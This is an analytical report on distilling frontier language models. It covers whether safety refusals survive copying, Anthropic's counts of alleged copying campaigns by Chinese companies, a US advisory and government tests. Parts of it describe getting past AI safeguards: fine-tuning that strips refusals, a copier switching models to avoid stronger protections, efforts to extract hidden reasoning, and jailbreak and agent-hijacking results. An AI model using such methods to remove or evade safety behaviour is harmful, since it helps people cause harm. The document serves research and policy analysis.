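The result has held up with newer models and in distillation. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small chat models from larger, safety-trained ones by the same developers, using 15,000 everyday instructions. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 12% to 40% for the Llama student, from 12% to 20% for Gemma and from 18% to 31% for Qwen. Using safety-trained teachers didn't prevent the students from becoming less safe. But the increases can't be attributed to the teachers' text alone, because only half of the training loss came from the teacher and the other half rewarded matching the dataset's own reference answers.

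The format of the training data mattered a great deal. These students learned from examples marked up as chat, with special tokens around each turn. When Budathoki and colleagues trained students on the same material in plain text, Qwen's compliance stayed at 18% and Gemma's rose only to 14%, although Llama's still reached 30%. All the tests used the chat format, and training in one format may leave a model's behaviour in the other partly intact. But a copier building a chat product has an obvious reason to train in the chat format, which also gave better scores on ordinary instructions.

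Jahan and Sun (2025) report a more extreme case in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. They trained Llama-3-8B on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model, for about $12. The student gave unsafe answers to 86% of harmful medical prompts, compared with 46% before training. But the teacher gave unsafe answers to 66% of them, so there was little safety behaviour for the student to copy. The result shows how easily a student loses its own safety behaviour, but hardly tests whether a safe teacher's behaviour would transfer.

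Models distilled from reasoning models show similar losses in safety. In 2025 Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues found that distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 were less safe than the safety-trained models they started from.

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a copier could avoid the problem by collecting refusals as well. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that hides its reasoning, and trained three students on its answers. They then tested the students on other harmful prompts, some in languages not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, which was 3.1% for the teacher.

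| Student | Before | All of o1-mini's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Training on the full set of answers made Gemma and Qwen less safe, while Llama's change was within the noise. About a third of the answers dealt carefully with a sensitive topic instead of refusing, for example by discussing controversial history without endorsing anything. A larger model can do this well, but a small student may learn only to engage with such prompts. When the researchers trained the students on only the plain refusals, two of the three became safer than they had been at the start.

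Zhang, Liu and colleagues also suggest that the students failed because they saw the refusals without the policy or reasoning that produced them. Their experiment can't confirm this, since they had no version of the data that included the reasoning. The students also got worse at mathematics. Llama's accuracy on school word problems fell from 70% to 63%, and leaving out the careful answers didn't prevent this.

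### Passing on safety deliberately

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects text that the student writes, has given better results than copying safe answers. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher called SafeLM, whose developers had rewritten or replaced unsafe web pages in its pre-training data. The student was an ordinary model of the same size (1.7 billion parameters). All versions also went through conventional safety post-training. The researchers then fine-tuned each version on harmless school mathematics and measured the percentage of harmful requests it complied with, averaged over four tests.

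| Model | Before the mathematics | After |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Student with safety post-training alone | 2.6 | 14.2 |
| Student also distilled on the teacher's text | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| Student also distilled on its own text | 0.2 | 5.2 |

Both kinds of distillation produced a student that looked about as safe as the teacher, so a safety test at release would not have distinguished the two students. The difference appeared only after further training, when the student that had learned from the teacher's text lost its entire advantage over ordinary safety post-training. SafeLM is a poor general model, averaging 27% on ordinary tests, but the on-policy student kept its own average of 48%.

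Larger Llama students also benefited, though less. After the mathematics training, the 8-billion-parameter student complied with 11.9% of harmful requests, compared with 16.7% for the version without distillation. The distilled 1.7-billion-parameter student lost its advantage when at least a fifth of the later fine-tuning examples were harmful.

A copier of Claude or GPT can't use this method on them, because it requires the teacher's token probabilities. In Shang and colleagues' experiment, even the student trained on the teacher's text had those probabilities to learn from. But a copier can use the method with its own model as the teacher. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, repaired models fine-tuned on a mixture of database queries and harmful examples. They used the original, safe version of each model as the teacher for harmful prompts, and the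 fine-tuned version as the teacher for database queries. In one case, the harmful examples were in a plain format, and the fine-tuned Llama-2 complied with 61.9% of harmful requests in that format. After the repair, it complied with 20.1%, close to the original model's 18.6%, and wrote correct queries about as often as before. When the repair used Llama-2's usual chat format instead, the model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests in that format, compared with 1.7% for the original.

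After distilling a rival's coding skill, a copier could probably do the same, using its own earlier chat model as the safety teacher. Guo and colleagues didn't test this on models distilled from a closed teacher.

The copier may not need an earlier safe version. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a teacher by altering a model's activations so that it refused almost everything, the reverse of König and colleagues' method. Building the teacher took 160 harmful prompts. They then trained the original model on another 100, letting the teacher influence only the 50 tokens most closely associated with refusing. Qwen2.5-7B's average compliance with harmful requests fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and its general abilities were unchanged. Llama-3-8B's compliance barely changed, from 3.75% to 3.54%. Both models had already had safety training, so the experiment shows that a developer can strengthen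 existing refusals with few prompts, but it doesn't show that 100 prompts could create refusals in a base model.

Copiers can also use preference training, which doesn't depend on the rival. In *Imprinting*, Qwen2.5-7B had 21% compliance on HarmBench after distillation from the unaltered teacher, and a round of training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced this to 7%. When Tang and Yen instead had the student imitate example answers to the same kind of safety prompts, compliance rose to 60%. As with the o1-mini answers, imitation alone was a poor way to teach a model what to refuse. Some of the teacher's influence remained after preference training. The student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 39% of ManagerBench cases, compared with 52% for the student of the unaltered teacher.

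### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from using "safety" to mean several different things. Refusing a request is a narrow habit that depends heavily on how the reply begins, and training on almost anything else can disturb it. Choosing between a goal and somebody's welfare comes at the end of a chain of reasoning, and training on science answers may well change how a model weighs considerations. Qwen2.5-7B became more cautious on ManagerBench and more willing to answer harmful requests after the same distillation run, and this distinction makes the two results compatible.

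Differences in training data probably explain some of the differences in refusals. König and colleagues' students barely changed after training on about 1,000 answers that came from their own unaltered copies and that they might have written themselves. Budathoki and colleagues trained on 15,000 examples, with half of the loss coming from other people's wording, and found much more damage to refusals. A copier that trains on millions of responses unlike anything its own model would write should therefore expect that model's refusals to weaken.

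The student's initial safety also matters. Ministral complied with two thirds of the SORRY-Bench requests before distillation, so with a better-behaved teacher it had more room to improve than to get worse. Initial safety can't be the whole explanation, since the compliance rates of Granite and Qwen2.5-7B started out almost equal and moved in opposite directions.

Starting from the same model as the teacher matters most when the training text is unrelated to the trait, and less when the student learns from full reasoning or token probabilities. Commercial copying usually involves different starting models but very rich text. Some of Claude's general disposition could therefore reach a copy, judging by the evidence from *Imprinting*, but nobody has tested this with a frontier model as the teacher.

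The copier's intentions probably have the largest effect. If a copier collects coding trajectories and does nothing about safety, Anthropic's prediction is likely to be right. If it wants a model that refuses harmful requests, it has several ways to train one, and the best don't use the rival's outputs. The experiments are all on small models, so the cost of safety training at frontier scale is uncertain, but it was a small item in DeepSeek's published accounts for R1.

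### An asset that a copier may not want

A copier wants as much of the model's reasoning traces, tool use and grading as it can get. Safety behaviour is also expensive for the developer to produce, but a copier may want it, ignore it or train against it.

A company that sells a chatbot has good commercial reasons to want safety behaviour, because its customers don't want a product that explains how to make a weapon or one that refuses to discuss chemistry homework. Frontier developers have mostly learned where to draw the line between such requests, and how to decline politely while still offering something useful. A copier can easily record these answers, but in the o1-mini experiment, the careful answers near the line made students less safe. Plain refusals transferred well, but they are also the part a copier could most easily produce itself. The most valuable part of a frontier model's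 safety training thus seems to be the hardest to copy from outputs, at least for students of 2 to 8 billion parameters.

Reasoning traces might help safety behaviour carry over. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trains its reasoning models to recall the relevant part of a written safety policy and work through it before answering. Such a trace could show why the model answers a general question about a toxin but declines to give quantities, whereas the visible reply may contain only the result. A student trained on the reasoning might handle new cases better than one trained only on the replies. The trace could also show someone with bad intentions which details led the model to refuse. None of the experiments above trained students on a closed model's reasoning about safety, so its value to a copier is speculative.

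A copier may also want different limits from the original model's. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to write politically safe answers to sensitive questions, which suggests that DeepSeek wanted to shape what its model declines to say but was not interested in adopting Anthropic's rules.

If a copier ignores or removes the safety behaviour, the developer doesn't lose sales as a result. Much of the harm falls on people whom the copied model helps someone to hurt, and they are not party to any contract between the developer and its users. Unless customers or regulators penalise the copier for that harm, it has less reason to replace the missing safety training than to fix a weakness in coding.

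The size of the public loss depends on what else the copier took and how it releases the model. Lacking refusals hardly makes a student more dangerous if it learned only to write tidier summaries, but could do so if it gained real skill in cyber-offence. A copier that keeps the weights on its own servers can add filters later and ban abusive customers. If it publishes the weights, anyone can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, as Qi and colleagues showed, so even a copy that inherited all of Claude's safety behaviour might not keep it for long.

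## What suspected copiers asked for, and what their models show

American developers say the companies that copied their models mostly asked for reasoning, coding and agent work. Several also had the models grade answers and write training tasks. None of the accounts below describes an attempt to copy refusals. The requests are fairly good evidence of what rival developers want from a frontier model, but much weaker evidence of what they gained, since outsiders don't know which outputs went into training or how good the resulting models would have been without them.

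### Anthropic's counts

Most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute and has asked the US government to penalise copiers. It published its first counts in February 2026. In June it accused Alibaba in a letter to senators and White House officials, which Eastland described for Bloomberg in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, adds counts for five companies. Anthropic says it linked the campaigns to specific companies with high confidence, using evidence such as network addresses and request metadata, but outsiders can't check this.

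| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading by rubric, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
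| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | New versions of its own users' sessions, judgements of answers |
| Alibaba | April to June 2026 | 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Written-out reasoning on agent work, software engineering and long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces, answers to its own customers' requests |
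| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, grades, training tasks |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces, answers to its own customers' requests |

Both Alibaba counts cover May and at least part of June, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the larger includes the smaller, so the combined total could be from about 151 million to about 180 million. The June letter mentions almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, while the September report describes one pool of nearly 5,000 and a second of unstated size, so the two counts may not cover the same traffic.

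The periods also differ in length. DeepSeek's July count averages about 860,000 exchanges a day and Alibaba's larger count about 1.6 million, with a peak of nearly 3 million. DeepSeek had by far the smallest count in February, but its total for two weeks in July was about 80 times as large. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

### The requests by kind

Anthropic says that by the summer of 2026, Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu were all trying to get Claude's full reasoning. This fits the experiments on tool use, where a student trained on a teacher's tool calls without the reasoning gained nothing. According to Anthropic, Alibaba turned the reasoning into fine-tuning data for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. Alibaba released the first Qwen 3.5 model in February, so the exchanges counted from May onwards can't have been used to train it.

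Requests for grading have become more varied. In February Anthropic reported only that DeepSeek had used Claude as a reward model. By September it described a training pipeline at Zhipu in which Claude judged other models' outputs, filtered training data, and wrote tasks with solutions and tests. For one project, Zhipu's researchers built hacking challenges from public lists of software flaws and had another American developer's best model solve them. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Xiaomi also had Claude judge answers, and had it rebuild the software environments its users had been working in. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its own RL environments. All of this work substitutes for training materials that Anthropic keeps private.

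Only DeepSeek's requests dealt with what a model should decline to say. DeepSeek asked for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, and Anthropic thinks it probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from such topics. DeepSeek's released models do behave this way. *US tests Chinese AI models for ideological bias favoring Beijing, memo reveals*, a Reuters report carried by The Telegraph India, describes how US officials tested R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 on politically sensitive questions in mid-2025. The Chinese models were much more likely than American ones to repeat Beijing's positions, and each new version showed more signs of censorship. But Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules anyway, so the tests don't show that these requests had any effect.

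Copiers seem to prefer the newest model. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But copiers will settle for another model. Zhipu first tried to get hacking skills from Claude Fable. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu switched to Opus 4.6 and the other developer's model because its staff thought those had weaker protections.

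Three companies also sent Claude their own customers' requests, which gave them realistic tasks for free. Such tasks are otherwise expensive to make. Anthropic says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude over ten days and showed the answers to customers who thought they were using Kimi, Moonshot's own model. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers who used coding tools such as Claude Code. Xiaomi saved its users' sessions and replayed them through Claude later, without showing users the results. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one of its models to collect more sessions.

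### Accounts from other sources

Other American developers have published much less. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the companies it had investigated. Lawfare noted that Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, which would be a few hours' traffic for Alibaba. Some copying also happens between American companies. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his AI company, xAI, had trained models on OpenAI's output.

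The three US agencies behind the September 2026 advisory name six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their list of what the companies wanted is broader than Anthropic's. For DeepSeek it includes legal work, creative and workplace writing, and question answering, and for Alibaba it includes customer service dialogue and the creation of images and characters. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies accuse Z.AI of having taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop reasoning.

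Public documents show a more ordinary kind of distillation. After the advisory appeared, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. In another paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A third team, which included researchers from the food-delivery company Meituan, had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then trained a smaller model on those plans.

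An earlier Reuters review covered more than 80 papers and patents with links to the Chinese military. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) quotes the analyst Sunny Cheung as saying the researchers are trying to transfer expensive, proprietary reasoning into smaller models they can run themselves. Two of the cases it describes are more modest. One unit had GPT-3.5 summarise source code and trained a domestic model on the summaries, because it couldn't send classified code to an outside company. Researchers at a university close to the arms industry used Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a model that classifies social media posts. Neither GPT-3.5 nor Claude 3 Haiku was built to reason at length, so these two teams wanted a cheap source of labelled text.

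### Why exchange counts measure demand

Anthropic doesn't define an exchange. If it means one request and one response, an agent that takes 50 turns to finish a task produces 50 exchanges. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges could then be 151 million separate problems or about 3 million 50-turn runs, which would make very different training sets.

Many exchanges also produced nothing to train on, or nothing new. Zhipu sent more than 3 million requests over ten days, most of them to clean up text it had already collected. Another company sent over 12,000 requests to test ways of obtaining the hidden reasoning, and most of them failed. Moonshot's relayed requests served its customers whether or not it kept the answers. Alibaba's staff also used Claude for ordinary research and engineering, which may have helped them build better models without any distillation.

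The benefit doesn't grow in proportion to the number of exchanges either. In *s1*, training on 59,000 traces did little better than training on 1,000 well-chosen ones, and the *SWE-smith* student made large gains with about 5,000 trajectories. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains in agentic work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This is a reason to take even the smaller campaigns seriously, but it also means that much of the data from the largest one may have been surplus.

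A small number of exchanges can matter if they are the right kind. DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges would be a minor addition to a fine-tuning set the size of R1's, which had about 800,000 examples. If all of them were grades, they would be enough for nearly four RL runs of 40,000 attempts each, but Anthropic doesn't say how many were grades.

High demand suggests that the companies' staff thought the outputs were worth having. The companies kept going after repeated bans, and Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic closed the first. But a large company can easily spend a lot on data that turns out to be little use, particularly if the data is cheap.

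### One campaign at list price

The table shows what all 151 million exchanges would have cost Alibaba at the list price of recent Claude Opus models, which is $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The three exchange lengths are guesses, because Anthropic hasn't published the real ones.

| Type of exchange | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost of one | Cost of 151 million |
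|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 1,000 | 1,000 | $0.03 | $4.5 million |
| Problem with written-out reasoning | 5,000 | 3,000 | $0.10 | $15 million |
| One turn of a long agent run | 30,000 | 2,000 | $0.20 | $30 million |

Discounts for repeated input could cut the last figure by more than half, since an agent resends most of the same text at every turn. The middle figure is about fifty times the GPU cost of R1's post-training, so copying on this scale is expensive by the standards of DeepSeek's published accounts. But the middle figure is about 0.25% of the $5.93 billion or more that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

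A copier can also use the same text many times. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query, since a team can keep the useful answers and train a local model on them.

Alibaba probably paid much less than list price. Anthropic says the services that sold access to copiers relied partly on stolen cards and keys, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that companies saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Knowingly paying $15 million would mean that Alibaba expected the data to be worth about that much, but a smaller bill would be weaker evidence of the data's value.

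The middle case also implies about 450 billion output tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as in R1's fine-tuning set. The agencies report only "billions of tokens" for all six companies since late 2024. If that meant 10 billion, Alibaba's exchanges would average fewer than 70 tokens each even if all of those tokens were Alibaba's, which is too short for a reasoning trace. The agencies probably used the phrase loosely or counted only part of the traffic.

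### The dates in the agencies' advisory

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Several of the twelve weren't available in that period. DeepSeek released new versions of R1 and V3 during 2025, and the table shows which came out after each American model.

| American model on the list | Release | Later versions of R1 and V3 |
|---|---|---|
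| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | All |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March), R1-0528 (May), V3.1 (August), V3.2 (December) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1-0528, V3.1, V3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, V3.1, V3.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, V3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, V3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 |

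The other two names, GPT-4 Mini and GPT-4 Nano, don't match any product exactly. They may refer to the small versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

If "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2, DeepSeek could have trained some version of it on every model named. But V3.1 came out only two weeks after GPT-5, which leaves little time to collect outputs and train on them. Including later versions also doesn't explain the mid-year end date, because Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out in August or September. Those three models and Grok 4 came out too late to contribute to any version of R1, the last of which appeared in May. The agencies may have merged evidence from several periods under one date.

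The problem is most serious for the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. As with the original V3, the only models on the agencies' list that were on sale in time were the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, and none of them wrote long reasoning traces. The American model that did, OpenAI's o1, hid its reasoning and isn't on the list. So the advisory gives no plausible source for the long reasoning that set R1 apart, though DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4o's answers for other parts of its training.

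A few other entries raise similar questions. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but M2 was released in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. Here too, the agencies may have meant a later version, M2.1. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a licence that lets anyone train on its outputs.

The agencies also say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and, as Eastland reported, had to switch it off for more than a week that month because of US export controls. Moonshot released K3 in July, so it would have had a few weeks at most to use Fable's data, enough for some late fine-tuning but not for most of the training. Anthropic says that only one of the cases in its September report involved Fable or Mythos. The report describes Zhipu's attempt to copy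 from Fable, but for Moonshot it mentions mainly Opus. The agencies may have had other evidence, but they haven't published it.

None of this shows that the campaigns didn't happen, but the advisory is a poor source for which American model contributed to which Chinese one. Estimating the benefit would require knowing that.

### Replies from China

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations, saying that Washington is pursuing AI "hegemonism" and that American companies do similar things, according to Military Times. Its officials took a softer line in private at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026. A US official told Reuters that they described distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no specific commitment. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation as a way to get cheaper models into factories, but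 don't tell companies to distil American models. NDTV reports that Chinese developers have asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its output begins.

Moonshot denied that it had built K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations. This doesn't rule out some copying, since a company can do most of the work on a model itself and still use Claude's outputs in fine-tuning. Alibaba had no comment on the June letter.

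DeepSeek gave the most specific answer, a year before the advisory. According to Scientific American, when Nature reviewed the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, which include text that other companies' models had written. Their answer covers only the original R1, not the campaigns that Anthropic describes in 2026.

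### Resemblance between the models

If a Chinese model had trained on a lot of Claude's reasoning, it might have picked up some of Claude's habits. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, looked for such habits by comparing open models with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They began an open model's reasoning with the first few words of Opus's reasoning, then let the model continue freely and write its answer.

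In the first comparison, they used 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert-level test, and gave each model the first 1% of Opus's reasoning, which was sometimes just "St. Bonaventure" or "This is about Old Russian". They then measured how many words and short phrases the model's visible answer shared with the beginning of Opus's answer. The scores below are for the closest match within batches of up to 100 answers. Inkling, the comparison model, comes from Thinking Machines.

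| Model | Subject | No opening | Opus's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Science and mathematics | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3 | Other | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | Science and mathematics | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling | Other | 0.239 | 0.241 |

When K3 was given the opening of Opus's reasoning, its answers moved towards Opus's on 29 of the 30 questions. When it was given the opening of Inkling's reasoning instead, its answers did not move significantly towards Inkling's. But without an opening, Inkling's answers were more like Opus's than K3's were, so any Claude style K3 has doesn't show much in normal use.

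The second comparison covered the models' reasoning on 90 mathematics and programming problems, with an opening of only four words. Panfilov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell each model's reasoning from Opus's. A score of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance. With Opus's opening, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.97 for K3 and from 0.99 to 0.94 for GLM-5.2, a Zhipu model. Both models also began to use some phrases common in Opus's reasoning, such as "hmm let me reconsider". DeepSeek-V3.1 and Inkling showed no comparable change.

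These shifts are small, and the classifier could still tell the models apart almost every time. K3 also moved just as far, from 1.00 to 0.98, towards its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, when given an opening from that model.

The length of the reasoning changed more. K3's median fell from 5,700 tokens to 2,500 after Opus's opening, and GLM-5.2's fell from 17,600 to 7,800, while Opus used about 1,100. The four-word opening contains no instruction to be brief, so the shorter reasoning must come from something the models had already learned. Some of the effect isn't specific to Opus, since an opening from K2.5 also shortened K3's reasoning, to 3,500 tokens. Reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Inkling stayed at its usual length.

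Panfilov and colleagues found no sign that any model had memorised Opus's reasoning. K3 came closest, but would need around 10 billion attempts to reproduce a 16-token passage. They say their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". They had few problems to work with, their copies of Opus's reasoning may contain errors, and they could not control how each provider ran its models.

K3 could have picked up Claude's style in other ways, for example from transcripts users had posted online. The comparison models aren't ideal either. DeepSeek-V3.1 came out in August 2025, long before Opus 4.8, so it can't show what DeepSeek allegedly took in 2026. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Inkling's developers started its fine-tuning with synthetic data from Kimi K2.5, so Inkling isn't independent of Moonshot. But K2.5 didn't move towards Opus in these tests, which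 suggests that K3's habit was new for Moonshot's models. Panfilov and colleagues didn't include a Qwen model, so nobody has made this comparison for the company with the largest alleged campaign.

The two models that resembled Opus, K3 and GLM-5.2, come from companies that the agencies accuse of taking Claude's reasoning in 2026. This makes it more likely that the companies used some of Claude's text to train them. But a model can learn a teacher's phrases without gaining its ability, and none of these measurements tested whether the Opus-like reasoning solved more problems.

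### Government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 models in September 2025. The best American model did better on almost every test. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Copiers later asked Claude for coding more than anything else, which would make sense if they were trying to fix a known weakness.

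The differences were larger on safety. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

These results fit Anthropic's claim that copied models lose their safeguards, but they don't test it. CAISI compared finished products from different companies, so differences in base models, safety budgets and company priorities affect the scores. DeepSeek may have done less safety training. A fair test would need two versions of one model, one trained on American outputs and one not, and nobody outside DeepSeek could build them. CAISI also ran DeepSeek's downloadable weights on its own servers but used most of the American models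 through their developers' services, where external safeguards may have blocked some requests.

All three models came out before almost all of the exchanges that Anthropic has counted, so their test scores can't reflect what copiers gained from those exchanges. CAISI also belongs to one of the governments in the dispute, though its tests are more detailed than anything in the advisory.

### How much Chinese progress owes to copying

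The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy, not merely a supplement to it, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. In an April 2026 White House memo, Michael Kratsios said copying lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

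Scale alone is a weak argument for the agencies' view, for the reasons given above about exchange counts. Differences in companies' resources provide a better one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that most of the major advances, such as scaling laws and reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of compute, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. The paper gives both as reasons to doubt that companies with less compute find new software ideas faster. If they don't, copying is an obvious possible explanation for their rapid progress. But companies can copy published methods as well as model outputs, and copying methods wouldn't require querying Claude.

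*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a critic of the agencies' position, accepts that frontier outputs are a very efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, especially if the developer adds them before post-training begins. But it argues that they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that losing them wouldn't slow the companies much. The experiments on reasoning traces lend this some support, since distillation before RL added little when the student's base model was strong.

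The companies' published work also suggests that their models don't rely mainly on copying. DeepSeek paid for large RL runs, and Moonshot built thousands of artificial tools to train K2. A company that could get everything it needed from Claude would have had little reason to spend this money. But companies choose what to publish, and none would describe a forbidden source of data in a technical report.

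Nathan Lambert, one of the more persistent critics of strong claims about distillation, notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open models are now good enough to serve as teachers. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 this way for Inkling. Because developers can distil without using Claude or GPT, it is hard to say where a given skill came from. If an open model had itself learned from Claude, though, models trained on its outputs could still pick up some of Claude's influence indirectly.

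Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and at its release led a coding leaderboard run by Arena, a company that ranks models, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenges the view that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3's rank is good evidence that Moonshot can train models well, though it doesn't settle what part Claude's text played. Pure imitation would have trouble producing a model that beats its teacher across the board, but this leaderboard covers only coding, and a copier can start from a rival's outputs and then improve on them with RL.

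Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to copying would temporarily set back the companies that rely on it. Independent companies would suffer most, because large technology companies have their own data, such as Xiaomi's from its devices and ByteDance's from its videos. A temporary setback seems more plausible than no effect or a lasting one. Alibaba ran the largest copying campaign on record despite being a large technology company with its own data, so it evidently saw some advantage in Claude's outputs. But it was already building competitive models before then, and it could probably replace part of what it took with its own RL or with open teacher models, though this would take more compute and time.
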